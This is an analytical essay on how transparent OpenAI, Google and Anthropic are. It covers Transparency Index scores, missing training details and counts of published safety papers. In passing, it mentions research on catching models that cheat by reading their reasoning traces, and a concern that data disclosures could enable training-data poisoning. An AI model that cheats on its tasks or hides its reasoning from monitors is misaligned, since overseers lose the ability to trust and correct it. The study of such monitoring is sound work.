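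Two researchers score each answer separately and then settle any disagreements. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that they initially agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. Companies can then correct or add to their answers, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average, so a score depends partly on how much effort a company puts into responding.

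| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

When the index began, Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, said that companies were becoming less transparent (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023). Scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, but the researchers changed their method both times, so the differences may not reflect real changes in transparency.

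The researchers behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index searched for public information themselves in 2023. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and many companies disclosed information they had never published, so the index itself caused part of that year's rise in scores. For 2025 they rewrote most of the questions, keeping nine unchanged, adapting 36 and adding 55. They also made some questions harder. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

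Anthropic's 2025 score is based on a report that the researchers compiled from public sources, because Anthropic did not submit one. Anthropic commented on the report. Reports compiled by the researchers scored about half as much on average as those that companies wrote, so Anthropic might have scored higher if it had written its own. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

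OpenAI's 14-point fall is therefore a poor measure of how much more secretive it became. Harder questions probably don't explain the whole fall, though, because Google's score fell by only six points and Anthropic's by five, while IBM's rose from 64 to 95. Of the three laboratories, OpenAI had the highest score in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

### The answers that changed

Changes in individual answers are more reliable than changes in the totals. In 2024 OpenAI earned a point for naming Microsoft Azure as the supplier of GPT-4's computing power, but it named no supplier for o3. OpenAI also described how it enforced its usage rules in the GPT-4 system card, listing automated checks, human reviewers, warnings and bans. The o3 system card has much less on this.

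Concerns about safety or competition don't explain either omission very well. Knowing the name of a cloud company wouldn't help a criminal and would hardly help a rival. OpenAI may instead have put less work into the later document.

Anthropic did better on some of the new questions. It earned three of the five points for data on how people use its models, partly by publishing an analysis of a million conversations with Claude. OpenAI earned one of these points and Google none.

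The table compares what the companies disclose about building models with what they disclose about risk. It gives the points each company earned in the 2025 results on the most relevant subjects.

| Subject, with number of questions | OpenAI (o3) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | Anthropic (Claude 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company obtained its data (12) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Size and content of the data (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
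| Computing power, energy and emissions (9) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Size, design and running requirements of the model (4) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Risks (5) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Safeguards trained into the model (5) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

On the 30 questions about data, computing and design, OpenAI earned one point, Anthropic four and Google five. On the ten questions about risks and safeguards, OpenAI and Anthropic earned seven each and Google three. So OpenAI and Anthropic both follow the pattern OpenAI set with GPT-4, when it withheld the design and published a system card. They scored the same on 85 of the 100 questions, even though Anthropic has a stated rule about what it publishes and OpenAI does not.

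Google disclosed little on either subject. It did not earn the point for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results when the model comes out, which is consistent with its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even where scores on risk are better, outsiders may be unable to check the results. Of the 13 companies, only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities.

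IBM earned every available point on data and computing, and Wan and colleagues concluded from this that secrecy is largely a company's own choice. Nothing forces a company to be secretive, but OpenAI would give up more valuable information than IBM did by answering the same questions. IBM put the whole cost of its model at about $10 million. It also had a reason to disclose, because it sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying.

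### Missing training details

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate annual report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has the most recent figures on disclosure. It found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, as listed by the research group Epoch AI, without their training code, and made the code open source for only four. In 2020, the numbers of models with open and unreleased code were about equal.

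OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also stopped disclosing the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the length of training for several of their largest models, which has distorted the public statistics. The largest reported models have stayed at around a trillion parameters for three years, but the true maximum has probably risen, because the companies most likely to exceed that size no longer publish their parameter counts. Epoch AI can still estimate computing power from a developer's hardware or, failing that, from the model's test results, and its estimates show that computing power has continued to grow.

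Epoch AI chooses its models by hand, so its list doesn't include every model. Companies produced 87 of the 95 models, and universities working alone produced only one. Some of the decline in open code may therefore have come from universities dropping out of the list rather than from companies changing their policies. The missing parameter counts are better evidence about the three laboratories, since OpenAI and DeepMind used to publish them.

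### Counts of safety papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counted 80 safety papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind published from January 2022 to July 2024. The researchers searched the companies' websites and a large public archive of papers. They included a paper if it dealt with making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse, and if it either appeared on a company's site or had a first author who worked at the company. They assigned each paper to the subject it fitted best.

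Four subjects accounted for 69 of the 80 papers: 31 were on better ways of using human feedback in training, 19 on interpretability, 10 on making models reliable in unusual situations, and nine on testing for dangerous abilities. The companies had published only one paper on deliberately creating small misaligned models to study, and two on designs that would be safe from the start. They had published none on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or on limiting the harm a model could do if it were already misaligned.

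Delaney and colleagues also asked which subjects companies had reason to study, whether to help their reputations, satisfy regulators or improve their products. They expected the companies to keep neglecting research on small misaligned models, interacting systems and safe designs, where they saw little incentive of any kind. Human feedback, the subject with the most papers, also makes chatbots more useful. So a company can publish many safety papers and still have a strong commercial interest in the results.

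The list of neglected subjects is now more than two years old. OpenAI's 2025 research on catching cheating models by reading their reasoning traces would probably count as work on one of them, limiting the harm from misaligned models. Delaney and colleagues also had to correct the study because an error in the code made the first version miss some relevant papers.

A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. It used a public research database and added papers from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI model helped identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. To avoid counting joint work twice, the study split credit for each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted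 as half a paper for OpenAI.

| | Generative AI papers, adjusted for authorship | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

These totals cover all generative AI research. Google's averages about 185 papers a year, which makes it easy to believe DeepMind's statement that it publishes hundreds a year. Across the five companies, which include Meta and Microsoft, about 16% of the papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% at the universities.

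The citation figures are less reliable. The database apparently missed OpenAI's main paper on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations, nearly three-quarters as many as all the OpenAI papers in the table combined.

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell generally between 2023 and 2024, and particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. The general fall could reflect a delay in adding recent papers to the database, but that would not easily explain the steeper fall at Google DeepMind. The timing fits Google's decision in February 2023 to hold papers back until it had used the work in products. The fall came too early to be an effect of the embargo that the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, unless DeepMind had introduced the embargo well before then.

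Strauss and colleagues were most concerned about research on models after their release. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright and other areas where mistakes can do serious harm. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of these areas, compared with 6% of the universities'. After the adjustment for authorship, the companies had published nine papers on medical uses, eight on misinformation, two on copyright, and six on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. None of the papers on such behaviour, from companies or universities, was about people becoming addicted to AI systems or forming relationships with them. The companies did better on factual and coding errors, with 24 papers to the universities' 28.

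A search for particular words will miss papers that use different ones, so the true numbers are probably higher. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, where companies put some of their findings about released products. But they reasonably point out that the companies have the best records of how their products affect people, and also the most to lose, in court or in sales, by publishing what those records show. A paper on a model's internal workings carries much less legal and commercial risk.

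### How more papers can mean less openness

All of these studies count what a laboratory has published, and none has a figure for everything it has discovered. This matters because the laboratories have grown so quickly. Suppose a growing laboratory does two and a half times as much research in its second year as in its first:

| | Finished, year 1 | Published, year 1 | Finished, year 2 | Published, year 2 |
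|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 40 | 36 | 100 | 90 |
| Capabilities research | 160 | 124 | 400 | 160 |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 500 | 250 |

The laboratory publishes 90 more papers in the second year, an increase of 56%. But the share of its research that it publishes falls from 80% to 50%, and the number of results it keeps secret rises from 40 to 250.

The laboratory also looks more devoted to safety than it is. Safety papers rise from 22.5% of its publications to 36%, although in both years safety is 20% of its research and it publishes 90% of that work. The share rises only because the laboratory withholds more of its capabilities research. A rising share of safety papers could therefore mean that a laboratory is doing more safety research, or only that it is publishing less of its other research.

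Delays are also hard to see in annual counts. If a laboratory finishes 100 papers a year at a steady rate and starts holding each new one for six months, it will release only 50 in the first year. It will release 100 every year after that, and its annual count will look normal even though every paper is six months late.

The counts also don't measure importance. A paper revealing one of Anthropic's $100 million secrets would count the same as a minor paper on an old benchmark. The Transparency Index has the same weakness. All 13 companies each earned one point for publishing their terms of use. Disclosing the computing power used in the final training run was also worth one point, but only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, did so.

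A score of zero doesn't show why a company withheld information, but the companies gave the index's researchers some reasons for their refusals. Google would not disclose computing power because exact figures could help competitors work out its approach and might also help "bad actors". It refused to describe its training data partly because someone might use the information to plant harmful material in the data. Anthropic explained 27 of its refusals, each time with the same sentence about protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". That sentence does not mention safety, although in 2023 Anthropic had said that it withheld capabilities research to avoid speeding up AI progress. The sentence reads like a stock reply, however, and may not reflect much thought.
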